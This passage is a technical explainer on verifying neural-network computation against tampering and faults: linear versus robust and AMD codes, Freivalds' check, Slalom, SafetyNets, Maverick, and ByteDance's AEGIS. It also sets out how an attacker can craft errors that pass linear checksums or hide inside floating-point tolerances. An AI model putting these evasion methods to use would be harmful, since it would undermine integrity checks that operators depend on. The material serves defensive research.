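x ⊕ d and P(x) ⊕ z ⊕ P(d) = P(x ⊕ d) ⊕ z

which is what the checker expects for the altered data. The secret z drops out because the parity is linear. The pattern must contain at least five flips, and Rowhammer doesn't let an attacker flip any bit at will, so the practical obstacle is real. But the 100 percent in the table refers to single flips.

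Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, WEP, had the same flaw. It appended an unkeyed checksum to each message and XORed both with a secret keystream. In *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed that an attacker could alter messages in transit and the receiver would still accept them.

A separate software layer in SANAI detects and repairs errors. It spreads the weights of each protected group across a network layer in an order that depends on the key. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips left a ResNet-18 trained on small images at 10.1 percent accuracy when the groups held neighbouring weights, because 22 groups had more errors than the code could correct. With the keyed order, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9 percent. In another test, 160 flips lowered an 8-billion-parameter language model's score on a general knowledge test from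 70 to 37 percent, and the repair restored it fully.

The protection depends on keeping the key secret and on how many of the weights are covered. Attackers who knew the code but not the key injected 1,300 errors into a small language model without damaging it. With the key, 650 errors were enough to ruin it. On the larger ImageNet task, with a tenth of the weights protected, the software repaired every protected group after 500 flips, but accuracy was still 1.5 percent because the flips had also hit unprotected weights. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the keyed repair is a cryptographic guarantee. As in RADAR, the checker and its seed must be out of the attacker's reach.

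### Codes built for malicious faults

Hardware security researchers judge a code by the error it is least likely to detect. *Detection and Correction of Malicious and Natural Faults in Cryptographic Modules* (Karp, Gay and colleagues, 2018) defines the masking probability of an error as the share of valid codewords (data together with their check symbols) that the error turns into other valid codewords. A code is robust if this probability is below 1 for every possible error, which is never true of a linear code. Boston University's *Lecture 16* (2018) notes that an attacker can use any valid codeword as the error, so a linear code has as many undetectable error patterns as codewords, counting the pattern that changes nothing.

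A small example shows how a nonlinear check escapes this. Let the data be one number x from 0 to 100, and do all arithmetic modulo 101. If the check symbol is 3x, an attacker can add a to the data and 3a to the check, and this passes for every x. If the check symbol is x², adding a to the data and b to the check passes only when

(x + a)² = x² + b, which means 2ax = b − a²

For any nonzero a, exactly one value of x satisfies this, so any error the attacker chooses passes for one data value in 101.

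Karp and colleagues built robust codes from a similar idea, using reciprocals instead of squares, and added the ability to correct single errors. They protected encryption circuits with these codes and disturbed the clock to cause a million faulty encryptions per design. The shorter codes, backed by a second check, missed at most 0.84 percent of the faults, and the longer ones missed none. But the glitches scattered errors roughly at random, so the test is weak evidence about a precise attacker. For the 4-bit symbols they used, the theoretical bound on the masking probability is 4/16, so the worst error for the main code could escape detection one time in four. For the AES cipher, the protected circuit took 388 logic blocks, compared with 173 for the unprotected circuit and 421 for three copies with a vote. Three copies also form a linear code, so the same error in all three goes undetected.

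The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses the error without knowing x. Someone who knows x can set b to 2ax + a² and always avoid detection. Robust codes can therefore protect against an attacker who disturbs a circuit from outside with a laser or a glitch, but not against a tampered accelerator, which has the data in its own registers.

Algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) codes drop the assumption about the data by adding randomness. Cramer, Dodis and colleagues, in *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing*, split the data into d symbols s_1 to s_d, each with q possible values, and draw a random symbol x. They store the data, x, and

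f = x^(d+2) + s_1·x + s_2·x² + … + s_d·x^d

with arithmetic in a finite field of q elements (d + 2 must not be a multiple of the field's characteristic, the number of ones that add up to zero). If an attacker adds chosen amounts to any of these, the change goes unnoticed only when x solves an equation of degree at most d + 1. Such an equation has at most d + 1 solutions, so the soundness error is at most (d + 1)/q, even if the attacker knows all the data. The leading power x^(d+2) prevents the attacker from shifting x and adjusting the data to match. Protecting a megabyte with a soundness error of 2^−128 takes fewer than 300 extra bits.

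The code has no key, but the attacker must not be able to read the stored x. *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters* (Aggarwal, Kazana and Obremski, 2025) shows that no such code can be secure unless 2ρ + κ < 1, where ρ is the fraction of the codeword the attacker learns and κ is the fraction that is data. The code therefore cannot be secure once the attacker learns half as many bits as it adds to the data, or about 150 bits in the megabyte example.

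### Checksums and authentication codes

A message authentication code protects data that the attacker can read. Anyone can compute a checksum, but computing an authentication tag requires a secret key. A simple version for one number s, modulo a large prime p, is

tag = k·s + z

where k and z are secret and z is new for each message. Seeing s and its tag reveals nothing about k, since for every possible k there is a z that fits. To change s by a, the attacker must change the tag by k·a, and a guess succeeds with probability 1/p. WEP and SANAI's Design A hide only z. Their equivalent of k is public, so an attacker can calculate the required change exactly.

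An authentication code is enough to protect weights on their way from storage to the chip if the component that verifies the tag is trustworthy. It can't verify a matrix product, because no tag exists for a result that hasn't been computed yet. Robust and AMD codes can't either, because their nonlinear check symbols don't carry over from the factors to the product. A linear checksum does carry over, because X(Wr) = (XW)r for any vector r. A check on the multiplication has to keep that linearity and keep r secret, so that an attacker must find an error E with Er = 0 without knowing r.

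## Slalom: checking an untrusted GPU with a secret random vector

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rusins Freivalds described a check on matrix products that meets both requirements. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the checker draws a random vector r, computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with Cr. If C is correct, then in exact arithmetic

A(Br) = Cr

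always holds. If C is wrong, the two sides usually differ. For n by n matrices the check takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications, and the product itself takes n³. At n = 4,096 that is 50 million multiplications against 69 billion, or 0.07 percent.

### How often a wrong product passes

Huang and Abraham's row sums are the special case in which every entry of r is 1, which is why the sum-preserving error E passes them. With a general r,

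Er = (r_1 − r_2, r_2 − r_1)

so E escapes only if the two entries of r are equal. Suppose the checker sets each entry to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss E, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) catch it. With r = (1, 0), for instance, A(Br) is (19, 43) in the worked example, but the first column of the tampered product is (20, 42). E therefore passes half the time. If the checker instead works modulo a prime p and draws each entry from the numbers 0 to p − 1, the entries are equal with probability 1/p, which is about one in 17 million for a 24-bit prime.

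E can also arise by accident. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) describes a memory fault that swaps two columns of a product. In the paper's 2 by 2 example, the swap adds exactly E, and the result passes the fixed checksums.

The argument extends to every possible error, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives it in a single line for 0/1 vectors. Let D = AB − C, and suppose that its entry D_jk is not zero. Entry j of Dr is

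D_jk·r_k + (terms that involve only the other entries of r)

Whatever the other entries are, at most one value of r_k makes this zero. If the checker draws r_k uniformly from a set S, it hits that value with probability at most 1/|S|. The bound doesn't depend on A, B or how the attacker chose the error, so the attacker has no equivalent of E to look for.

With k independent vectors, the soundness error falls to 1/|S|^k. Ten 0/1 vectors bring it to about one in a thousand, and forty to about one in a trillion. Multiplying by the vectors one at a time uses a GPU inefficiently. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) packed ten vectors into a narrow matrix and ran the same arithmetic six to seven times faster on an Nvidia H100.

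### The answer comes before the random vector

The bound holds only if the GPU commits to its answer before it has access to r. If it has access to r = (3, 5), it can add any multiple of (5, −3) to any row of the product and still pass the check, because 5·3 − 3·5 = 0. The checker can draw a new r after each answer arrives, or keep one r secret and reuse it.

The GPU must also be unable to change the answer after the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists swapping a memory buffer between check and use among the attacks available to a malicious host machine. The paper proposes a trusted module beside the GPU's cache that freezes the submitted bytes before deriving its random challenge, then uses exactly those bytes.

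Reusing a secret vector weakens the check slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) state in *Slalom* that after N checks with the same secret r, the soundness error is at most N times that of one check. Correct answers always pass, so they reveal nothing about r, but each wrong answer tests a guess about it. If the GPU adds E and the check fails, an attacker learns that r_1 and r_2 differ, which rules out one in p possible values of r, and can try another error next time. If a guess succeeds, the same error will pass for every later product of that size until r changes. The checker should therefore replace r as soon as it catches a wrong answer.

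### How Slalom divides the work

Tramèr and Boneh built Slalom for a customer who sends data to a neural network on someone else's machine. The trusted checker is an Intel SGX enclave, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. The enclave can sign a statement of which code it is running, so a remote customer can confirm that it is running the right checker.

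Enclaves are slow, and SGX offered only 128 megabytes of protected memory at the time. Slalom therefore leaves the matrix products to an ordinary GPU. Before any input arrives, the enclave draws a secret vector s and computes Ws for the weights W of every layer. It then handles each layer in four steps:

1. The enclave sends the layer's input x to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns y, which should be xW.
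3. The enclave checks that y·s = x·(Ws).
4. If the check passes, the enclave applies the non-linear function to y itself, and the result becomes the next layer's input.

If Ws is computed in advance, each check takes one multiplication for every number in x and y, and the enclave does not need to hold the weights. For VGG16, an image-recognition network with 138 million weights, this reduces the enclave's memory use from 550 to 36 megabytes. The non-linear functions make up only about 1.5 percent of VGG16's computation on a single processor thread.

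Floating-point rounding on the GPU would interfere with the comparison, so Slalom uses integers modulo the prime p = 2^24 − 3 instead. It multiplies every weight and input by 256 and rounds to the nearest integer. For example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 95 and an input of 1.4 becomes 358, and their product is 34,010. Dividing by 256 and rounding again gives 133, which represents 133/256 = 0.520, close to the true product of 0.518. The scale of 256 is small enough that no value in the tested networks reaches p and wraps around.

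The entries of s range from −2^19 to 2^19, about a million values. The enclave checks each layer with two such vectors, which gives a soundness error of about 2^−40 per layer. For a network of 50 layers, the GPU has at most about one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong result accepted. One vector with 2^40 possible values per entry would be as strong, but its products would be too large for a 64-bit floating-point number to hold exactly.

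### Speed and accuracy

Tramèr and Boneh ran the enclave on one thread of a desktop Intel processor, with an Nvidia Titan Xp as the GPU. They compared Slalom with running the whole network inside the enclave, and measured accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test before and after the conversion to integers.

| Network | Speed compared with the enclave alone | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
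|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | up to 20.3 times | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| MobileNet | 3.6 times | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 76.9% (50 layers) | 76.4% (50 layers) |

MobileNet gains least because its designers had already minimized the arithmetic in each layer, and the check always needs at least two multiplications for every input and output. Removing one set of non-linear functions let the enclave check two layers in one step and raised MobileNet's speedup to 6.4.

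These figures depend on a slow baseline. The enclave alone processed 16 images a second with MobileNet, and the unprotected GPU processed 900. With Slalom the rate comes to about 58, or 6 percent of the unprotected GPU's rate. Tramèr and Boneh report that the GPU's work accounted for at most a tenth of Slalom's running time, so the GPU mostly waited for the enclave.

Slalom can also hide the input. The enclave adds a random vector to x before sending it, then subtracts that vector's precomputed product with W from the answer. With both hiding and checking, Slalom was 4 to 11 times faster than the enclave alone. Hiding the input should block a trojan like the one in the traffic-sign accelerator, which is triggered by a particular pattern in the image, because the GPU sees only random numbers. It would not block a trojan that is triggered at a set time.

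Slalom's checks depend on the enclave being secure. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge several attacks that leak data from SGX, and a leaked s would let the GPU choose errors that pass the check.

Slalom leaves training as an open problem. The check also applies to the backward pass, but the weights change at every step, so the precomputed Ws goes out of date. The enclave can instead put the random vector on the other side and check a whole batch at once by comparing (sᵀX)W with sᵀY, which requires multiplying W by one vector per batch. This takes little computation per input only when the batch is large. Converting to integers is also harder in training because the sizes of the weights change a lot.

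### Proofs without a trusted processor

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), which predates Slalom, does not use an enclave. The client is an ordinary computer that asks the server for a proof as well as an answer. The proof uses the sum-check protocol, which lets the client verify a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the server claims that g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2 sums to 4 over the four cases where each variable is 0 or 1.

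- The server adds up over x_2 only and sends the polynomial 4x_1. The client confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
- The client picks a random number, say x_1 = 7, where 4x_1 is 28. The server now has to show that g(7, x_2) adds up to 28, so it sends 7 + 14x_2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 21.
- The client picks x_2 = 5, where 7 + 14x_2 is 77, and computes g(7, 5) itself. This is also 77, so it accepts.

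A server that claimed 5 would have to send a false polynomial in its first message. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the client's random choice almost certainly exposes the difference. For n variables and a polynomial of degree d, the soundness error is nd/p.

An entry of a matrix product is also a sum, so a single chain of these exchanges can check a whole network, from the output layer back to the input. With p = 2^61 − 1, the soundness error is below 2^−30. The client and server exchange less than 8 kilobytes, whereas Slalom moves more than 50 megabytes between enclave and GPU for each VGG16 image. Ghodsi and colleagues found that producing the proof added less than 5 percent to the server's work, and that the client spent 8 to 80 times less time than it would have spent running the network.

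However, the protocol requires every step to be a polynomial. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which a polynomial cannot do, so SafetyNets squares each number instead. It also adds up neighbouring values where many image networks would take their maximum. Only the last layer, which the client computes, can use other functions. The networks had three or four layers and reached 99.4 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 75.2 percent on a speech-recognition task. Tramèr and Boneh ran the speech network in their enclave at over 3,500 inputs a second, against about 13 for SafetyNets on a notebook processor, but their approach requires trusting the manufacturer of the enclave's processor.

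Rounding is also an obstacle. Without it, the integers grow with every multiplication, and the prime has to grow with them. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) adds a proof that the server rounded correctly. In the example above, the server rounded 34,010 to 133 units of 256. It has to prove that the discarded part, 34,010 − 133·256 = −38, lies between −128 and 127, and that 133 is small enough not to have wrapped around the prime. A range proof does this without sending the numbers themselves. A similar method works for ReLU. For an input a, the server supplies a number y and proves that y is not negative and that y² = a². Then y must be |a|, and the output is (a + y)/2.

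This removes the restriction on activation functions, but the check is slow. For a digit-recognition network with about 10,000 weights, producing the proof took 230 milliseconds on a laptop and checking it took 154 milliseconds. Running the network takes only about 10,000 multiplications per image, which a laptop can finish in well under a millisecond, so at this size the client would do better to run the network than to check the proof.

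### Language models that write one token at a time

A language model processes all the tokens (word fragments) of a prompt together, so the input X of a layer has one row per token. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and X shrinks to a single row x. Computing xW takes m·n multiplications, and so does computing Wr, so a checker that draws a new r saves no work over computing xW itself. A precomputed secret vector still saves work, but replacing it requires reading all the model's weights.

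Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, suits Slalom even less. It multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text, so the checker has no fixed factor to prepare in advance. Its non-linear function, softmax, also needs an exponential for every pair of tokens. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The trusted side was Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine and has far more memory than SGX. Their own system leaves softmax to the GPU as well and has the trusted processor check it. For answers of 10,000 tokens, it was 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than a Slalom-style split but only 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than keeping the protected work on the trusted processor. The Slalom-style split was therefore slower than not using the GPU for that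 work, and it spent much of its time moving stored attention data back and forth.

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, attack the matrix-vector problem directly. The simplest way to check a vector y cheaply is to recompute a few of its entries at random. But if the server has changed one entry out of 4,096, recomputing 41 of them misses it 99 percent of the time. Maverick first stretches y with an error-correcting code, a linear rule that turns any non-zero vector into a longer one in which at least a fraction δ of the entries are non-zero. An error in one entry of y then appears all over the encoded vector. The client picks t random positions in it, multiplies each by a random number, adds them up, and compares the total with what the true weights predict. A wrong y passes one such check with probability at most

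(1 − δ)^t + 1/(q − 1)

where q is the size of the field. The first term covers the case where the client picks only positions with no error, and the second the case where the errors cancel. In a benchmark, Merbaum and colleagues used δ = 1/2, t = 31 and a 31-bit field, so the error was below one in a billion, and they ran the check twice.

For each check, the client needs only t rows of the encoded weights. Anyone can prepare the encoded weights from a public model and verify them, so they contain no secret. In the benchmark, multiplying a vector by a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix took 135 milliseconds on one processor thread, and the check took 4 milliseconds. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the check took as long as the multiplication.

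In a complete system, the server runs the model and streams the result of every matrix product to the client, which checks the products and recomputes attention and the other non-linear steps itself. The client has to match the server's non-linear results to the last bit on different hardware. Merbaum and colleagues therefore built those steps from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, which the floating-point standard requires all hardware to round identically, and fixed the order of the operations.

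The tests used two clients, a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU. With Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, the laptop generated about 8 tokens a second and the desktop about 18. This was 81 to 270 times faster than running the model locally with the program llama.cpp, but the model didn't fit in either machine's memory, so llama.cpp had to keep reading it from disk. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which neither machine could run locally, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens a second and the desktop 24 to 33. The network connection was the main limit on speed. For the laptop, each Qwen token required transferring 13.8 megabytes of intermediate results, while the check itself took only 8.5 milliseconds. Converting the weights to integers changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.04 percent for the Qwen models and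 0.2 percent for Llama 4.

The headline speeds don't depend on the new code, because in those runs the client prepared its secret challenges in advance and reused them, much as Slalom does. The code helps when the client wants new secrets for each request. With the code, preparing them took about 1.5 seconds for Qwen3-32B, compared with more than 7 seconds by the standard method. Short requests ran 1.5 to 3 times faster as a result, but longer ones were no faster. The encoded weights take up 256 gigabytes of disk space, eight times the size of the original weights.

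Maverick was less efficient when the trusted party was a GPU. Merbaum and colleagues paired a trusted Nvidia H200 with an untrusted one and ran the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while also hiding the prompt. Each token took 19 to 27 milliseconds on the trusted GPU and 22 on the untrusted one. This setup saves little computing time, but it may still be worthwhile if the model doesn't fit on the trusted GPU alone.

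### Floating-point arithmetic and small deliberate errors

Slalom, SafetyNets and Maverick avoid rounding error by computing with integers in a finite field. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the alternative is to keep floating-point numbers and accept differences between A(Br) and Cr below a tolerance ε.

Ji and colleagues adapted Freivalds' check to real numbers by drawing the entries of r from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In exact arithmetic a wrong product then escapes with probability zero. For E to pass, r_1 and r_2 would have to be exactly equal, and two draws from a continuous distribution never are. With a tolerance, the checker accepts any D for which every entry of Dr is at most ε in size. Entry i of Dr is itself normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation

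σ_i = √(D_i1² + D_i2² + … + D_in²)

so it falls within the tolerance with probability 2Φ(ε/σ_i) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an attacker multiplies E by a, then σ = a√2 in both rows, and the chance of escaping is:

| Size a of the error, compared with the tolerance | Passes one check | Passes ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 99.5% | 95% |
| half | 84% | 18% |
| equal | 52% | 0.15% |
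| double | 28% | 0.0003% |
| ten times | 5.6% | less than one in a trillion |

Repetition quickly rules out errors above the tolerance but barely helps catch errors well below it. *Kernel Contracts* also found a detection curve with three regions when it corrupted single entries of a product. Those tests used float32, but the paper notes that large training runs use bfloat16.

The width of the gap depends on how the operator sets ε. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets it to three times the ordinary rounding difference, measured on each device for each number format. In its example, the check rejected a corrupted product because the difference, 0.00201, exceeded the tolerance of 0.000606. A product computed in an 8-bit format also exceeded the tolerance meant for higher precision, and the system recomputed it with more accurate sums.

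We can roughly estimate how much an attacker could change within such a tolerance. Take a row of 4,096 bfloat16 results of similar size. Rounding changes each by about 0.2 percent in a random direction, and in the formula for σ these changes combine to √4,096 = 64 times the change in a single entry. The check can't distinguish this from a change of 64 times 0.2 percent, or about 13 percent, to one entry. With a threefold margin, the attacker could alter one number in every row by more than a third, up or down, and usually pass. The attacker could also shift all 4,096 entries by about their normal rounding error, but all towards a chosen wrong answer. If the checker runs on a different make of chip that rounds differently, the tolerance has to be wider still. An integer check doesn't have this weakness, because it rejects a change of one unit in the last place with the same probability as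 a change of a million.

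## AEGIS: checksums and repeated work in ByteDance's training runs

Slalom's exact integer checks do not suit large training runs, which use bfloat16 numbers and change the weights at every step. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance checks such runs for defective GPUs. The company's system, AEGIS, combines checksums in the style of Huang and Abraham with comparisons of work that training already does twice. In 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents of silent corruption and slowed training by 0.86 percent.

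Tests before deployment can miss defective chips because some faults cause errors only rarely and only for certain inputs. Lei and colleagues traced one such fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication about 920,000 times on the faulty GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they scaled the input matrices up or down, the errors occurred only within certain ranges. Only one of fifty identical runs of a small language model on this GPU produced a wrong loss.

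### Sensing first, confirming later

A checksum with a tight tolerance flags many correct products, and repeating each one immediately would delay training. AEGIS therefore works in two stages. A sensor runs a lightweight test as soon as a computation finishes. If the result looks suspicious, the sensor saves the few numbers needed to repeat part of the computation and adds a task to a queue. When the GPU is idle, a verifier repeats that part and compares the two results bit by bit. AEGIS reports a corruption only if they differ, and operators can then remove the GPU and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

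Large models are spread over many GPUs, which leaves the GPUs idle at times. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few successive layers and often has to wait for results from its neighbours. The verifier runs its tasks during these gaps, and runs any left over in a short fixed period at the end of each training step.

For the forward product Y = XW, the sensor saves only the row of X with the largest checksum error and the matching row of Y, because the weights W stay in the GPU's memory. Repeating one row of a batch of b takes 1/b of the work of the full product. The weight gradient XᵀD is harder because the training program soon discards both X and D. For this product, the sensor sums columns as well as rows, then saves one row, one column and the entry where they meet.

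Comparing results bit by bit requires bitwise determinism, which many fast GPU routines lack because they add numbers in whatever order parallel threads finish. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, rewrote such routines to train a language model on tens of thousands of accelerators. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), its deterministic attention gradient ran at 95 percent of the ordinary one's speed. Zheng and colleagues measured a speed difference of at most 0.01 percent for whole training steps at ByteDance.

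Rounding is repeatable on a deterministic GPU, but most of these hardware errors are not. If rounding alone pushed a checksum over the tolerance, the replay gives the same bits and the verifier drops the task. If the GPU made an intermittent error, the replay will probably give the correct result and expose the error. But the replay uses the weights in the suspect GPU's memory, so it evidently runs on that same GPU, and a GPU that makes the same mistake both times would pass. This may happen in practice, since some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied failed on every replay, while others failed about once in a hundred million.

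### Checksums before rounding

For matrix products, AEGIS uses the one-sided check that compares Ce with A(Be). It sums the chip's float32 totals inside the multiplication routine, before the chip rounds and stores them, whereas Khosla summed the entries of C after rounding to bfloat16.

For example, suppose a row of C has the totals 1.2345, 2.3456 and 3.4567, and the chip stores them with two digits as 1.2, 2.3 and 3.5. The stored numbers add up to 7.0, but the checksum A(Be) is 7.0368. Any tolerance that accepts this gap will also accept an error of 0.03 in one entry. The unrounded totals add up to exactly 7.0368, so checking them would detect a much smaller error.

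Lei and colleagues measured the difference in real training. They ran 500 steps without faults and recorded the median gap between the two float32 checksums for each kind of operation. They then added errors, scaled to that median, to random entries and counted how often each version of the check detected the errors.

| Size of the error, in multiples of the median float32 gap | Caught with bfloat16 sums | Caught with float32 sums |
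|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 80 percent in the top row is surprising, because rounding should hide an error a tenth the size of the usual gap. Presumably the tolerance was tight enough to flag many healthy products too, but Lei and colleagues do not give the number of false flags. In AEGIS a false flag triggers only a short replay, so the tolerance can be much tighter than in a system that stops training at every alarm. In production, bfloat16 sums did not locate any corruptions.

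Reading the totals early also means the checksum misses faults that occur while the chip rounds the totals or writes them to memory, because the totals were still correct when they were read.

Matrix checksums are not sufficient on their own, even at higher precision. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a float32 test that checked every linear layer in the forward and backward passes and caught only one of fifteen defective machines. On one machine, about 0.5 percent of the entries in the attention outputs had been wrong, by a factor of up to 1,120. The researchers estimated that this would change a row's total only about fivefold, too little to exceed their worst-case tolerance. AEGIS's tolerance is much tighter because it follows the gaps that actually occur. But Ma and colleagues also suggested that the check may have made errors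 rarer by leaving the GPUs less busy, and that many of the faults may lie outside matrix multiplication, where no matrix checksum can catch them.

### An identity in the attention layer

Attention works with three matrices, Q, K and V, each with one row per token. The GPU computes a score for every pair of tokens, S = QKᵀ (up to a scaling factor), and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

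p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_iN))

The output is O = PV, a weighted average of the rows of V for each token. In the backward pass, let dO hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to O. The gradient for V is then dV = PᵀdO. Because every row of P adds up to 1, Pe = e for a column e of ones, and so

eᵀdV = eᵀPᵀdO = (Pe)ᵀdO = eᵀdO

The columns of dV must therefore have the same totals as the columns of dO, whatever the text and the weights. Lei and colleagues use this identity as a checksum, and it takes nothing but additions. With two tokens:

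```
      P                dO              dV

 0.75   0.25         4    8          4    3
 0.50   0.50         2   −6          2   −1
                   ---------       ---------
                     6    2          6    2
```

The identity also tests part of the forward pass. P has an entry for every pair of tokens, so FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, does not store it. It saves only the logarithm of each row's denominator and recomputes the scores during the backward pass. Suppose the two exponentials in the first row are 3 and 1, which gives the weights 0.75 and 0.25. If the forward pass wrongly computes the second as 2, it saves the logarithm of 5 instead of 4. The backward pass recomputes 3 and 1 correctly but divides them by 5, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The columns of dV then total 5.2 and 0.4 instead of 6 and 2, and the check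 fails.

The checksum misses any error that leaves the row sums at 1. If the backward pass swapped the two weights in the first row, dV would have the rows (2, −1) and (4, 3), and the totals would still be 6 and 2. The checksum also misses wrong values in Q or K if the forward and backward passes both use them, since softmax turns any scores into weights that add up to 1. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in two small language models during training and found that forward-pass errors in Q and K did the most lasting damage, although the loss hardly moved at first. AEGIS has to catch these errors with its other sensors.

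The identity does not test the forward product PV either. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) covers that product by appending the row sums of V to V as an extra column. After multiplication by P, that column should equal the row sums of the output O. In a simulated attention chip, this check took about 4.6 percent more area and 1.5 percent more power, and it caught 97 to 99 percent of single bit flips. It misses errors in P, because a wrong P changes both sides of the comparison equally. AEGIS's identity catches such an error if the rows of P no longer add up to 1.

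### Fingerprints of repeated work

Large training runs repeat some of their computation to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them all would fill the GPU's memory. The run therefore discards many of them and computes them again when the backward pass needs them, a technique called activation recomputation. On a healthy, deterministic GPU, the recomputed results match the originals bit for bit.

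AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two sets, so it does not have to store the first set. To compute a fingerprint, it combines the bit patterns of all the numbers in an output with exclusive-or (XOR). Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 when an odd number of entries have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise. For example, the fingerprint of 0101 and 0011 is 0110. If the recomputation produces 0010 instead of 0011, the fingerprint becomes 0111, and the mismatch shows that one of the two runs was wrong.

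This comparison needs no tolerance, so it can catch errors in the lowest fraction bits, which checksums miss. It also works for any deterministic operation that training repeats, including normalisation and activation functions. FlashAttention's recomputation of S and P gives another pair of results to compare. AEGIS takes the fingerprint only at the end of each repeated chain of operations, assuming that an early error will change everything after it. This is usually true, but rounding can absorb a small error before then, while the gradient calculation still uses the wrong intermediate value.

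The fingerprints also catch faults in memory. On one GPU, a single bit of a saved number flipped between the forward and backward passes. The error-correcting code reported no error, but the fingerprints differed.

XOR misses errors that flip the same bit in two entries, because the changes cancel. Such errors are plausible, since a defective circuit often affects many entries. Xia and colleagues deliberately compute Q and K twice and compare fingerprints, and they add a second fingerprint that mixes each number with its position, which makes such changes less likely to cancel. Together with their other protections, this slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. They assume transient faults, which are unlikely to corrupt both computations identically. AEGIS mostly deals with permanent defects, which are more likely to corrupt both in the same way.

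Other groups repeat work on purpose. Meituan recomputes the attention gradient on the same chip at an adjustable interval and compares the results bit by bit. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) duplicates every operation. Like AEGIS, it reuses activation recomputation and fits the remaining repeats into idle time. This slowed training by 3 to 14 percent on up to 32 GPUs, far less than doubling all the work would, but several times AEGIS's overhead.

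### Tolerance, sampling and warnings

The matrix and attention checksums need a tolerance, which AEGIS adjusts during training. The gaps caused by ordinary rounding depend mainly on the size of the activations, which changes slowly during training. When a gap exceeds the current tolerance, AEGIS queues the computation for replay and raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it. If no more suspect computations appear for a while, it lowers the tolerance in steps, for example by halving it, until it is back at the baseline. This keeps a run of large rounding errors from flooding the queue, but it also loosens the check on later errors when a GPU makes several real ones in quick succession.

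Lei and colleagues measured how much the checksums slow error-free training on models with 70 and 268 billion parameters, using up to 1,024 GPUs. With row sums only, which leave part of the weight gradients unchecked, training slowed by about 1.6 percent on average. With both row and column sums, it slowed by 2.35 percent on average and 2.6 percent at worst. These figures include the time spent on fingerprints. Gao and colleagues measured a much higher overhead, 12 percent, for V-ABFT on Huawei's chip, partly because they timed only matrix products, while a training step also contains other work.

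In production, ByteDance reduces the overhead further by running the checksums on only a random fraction of the operations. The overhead falls roughly in proportion to that fraction, so the operators can decide how much overhead to accept and set the fraction to match, as they did to get the 0.86 percent figure.

AEGIS also issues warnings about results that never reached the replay stage. After each step, it compares the checksum gaps of the same operation across the replicas of the model. If one GPU's gap is far above the 90th percentile, for example a million times as large, AEGIS issues a warning without confirming an error. ByteDance received 21 warnings. Eleven led to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but no offline test could make it fail. Three occurred on different GPUs early in training, when activations are unusual, and were probably false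 alarms. Lei and colleagues do not explain the remaining one.

### 35 million GPU-hours

The 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, this rate is about one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate of one every week or two for its first Gemini models. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN. The training software would not have flagged the other 15.

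Fingerprints found 12 incidents, and the checksums and their warnings found six. These counts don't show how much better one method is than the other, because fingerprints cover more kinds of operation and the checksums ran on only a small sample. A training run with enough memory to do little recomputation would have to rely mostly on checksums.

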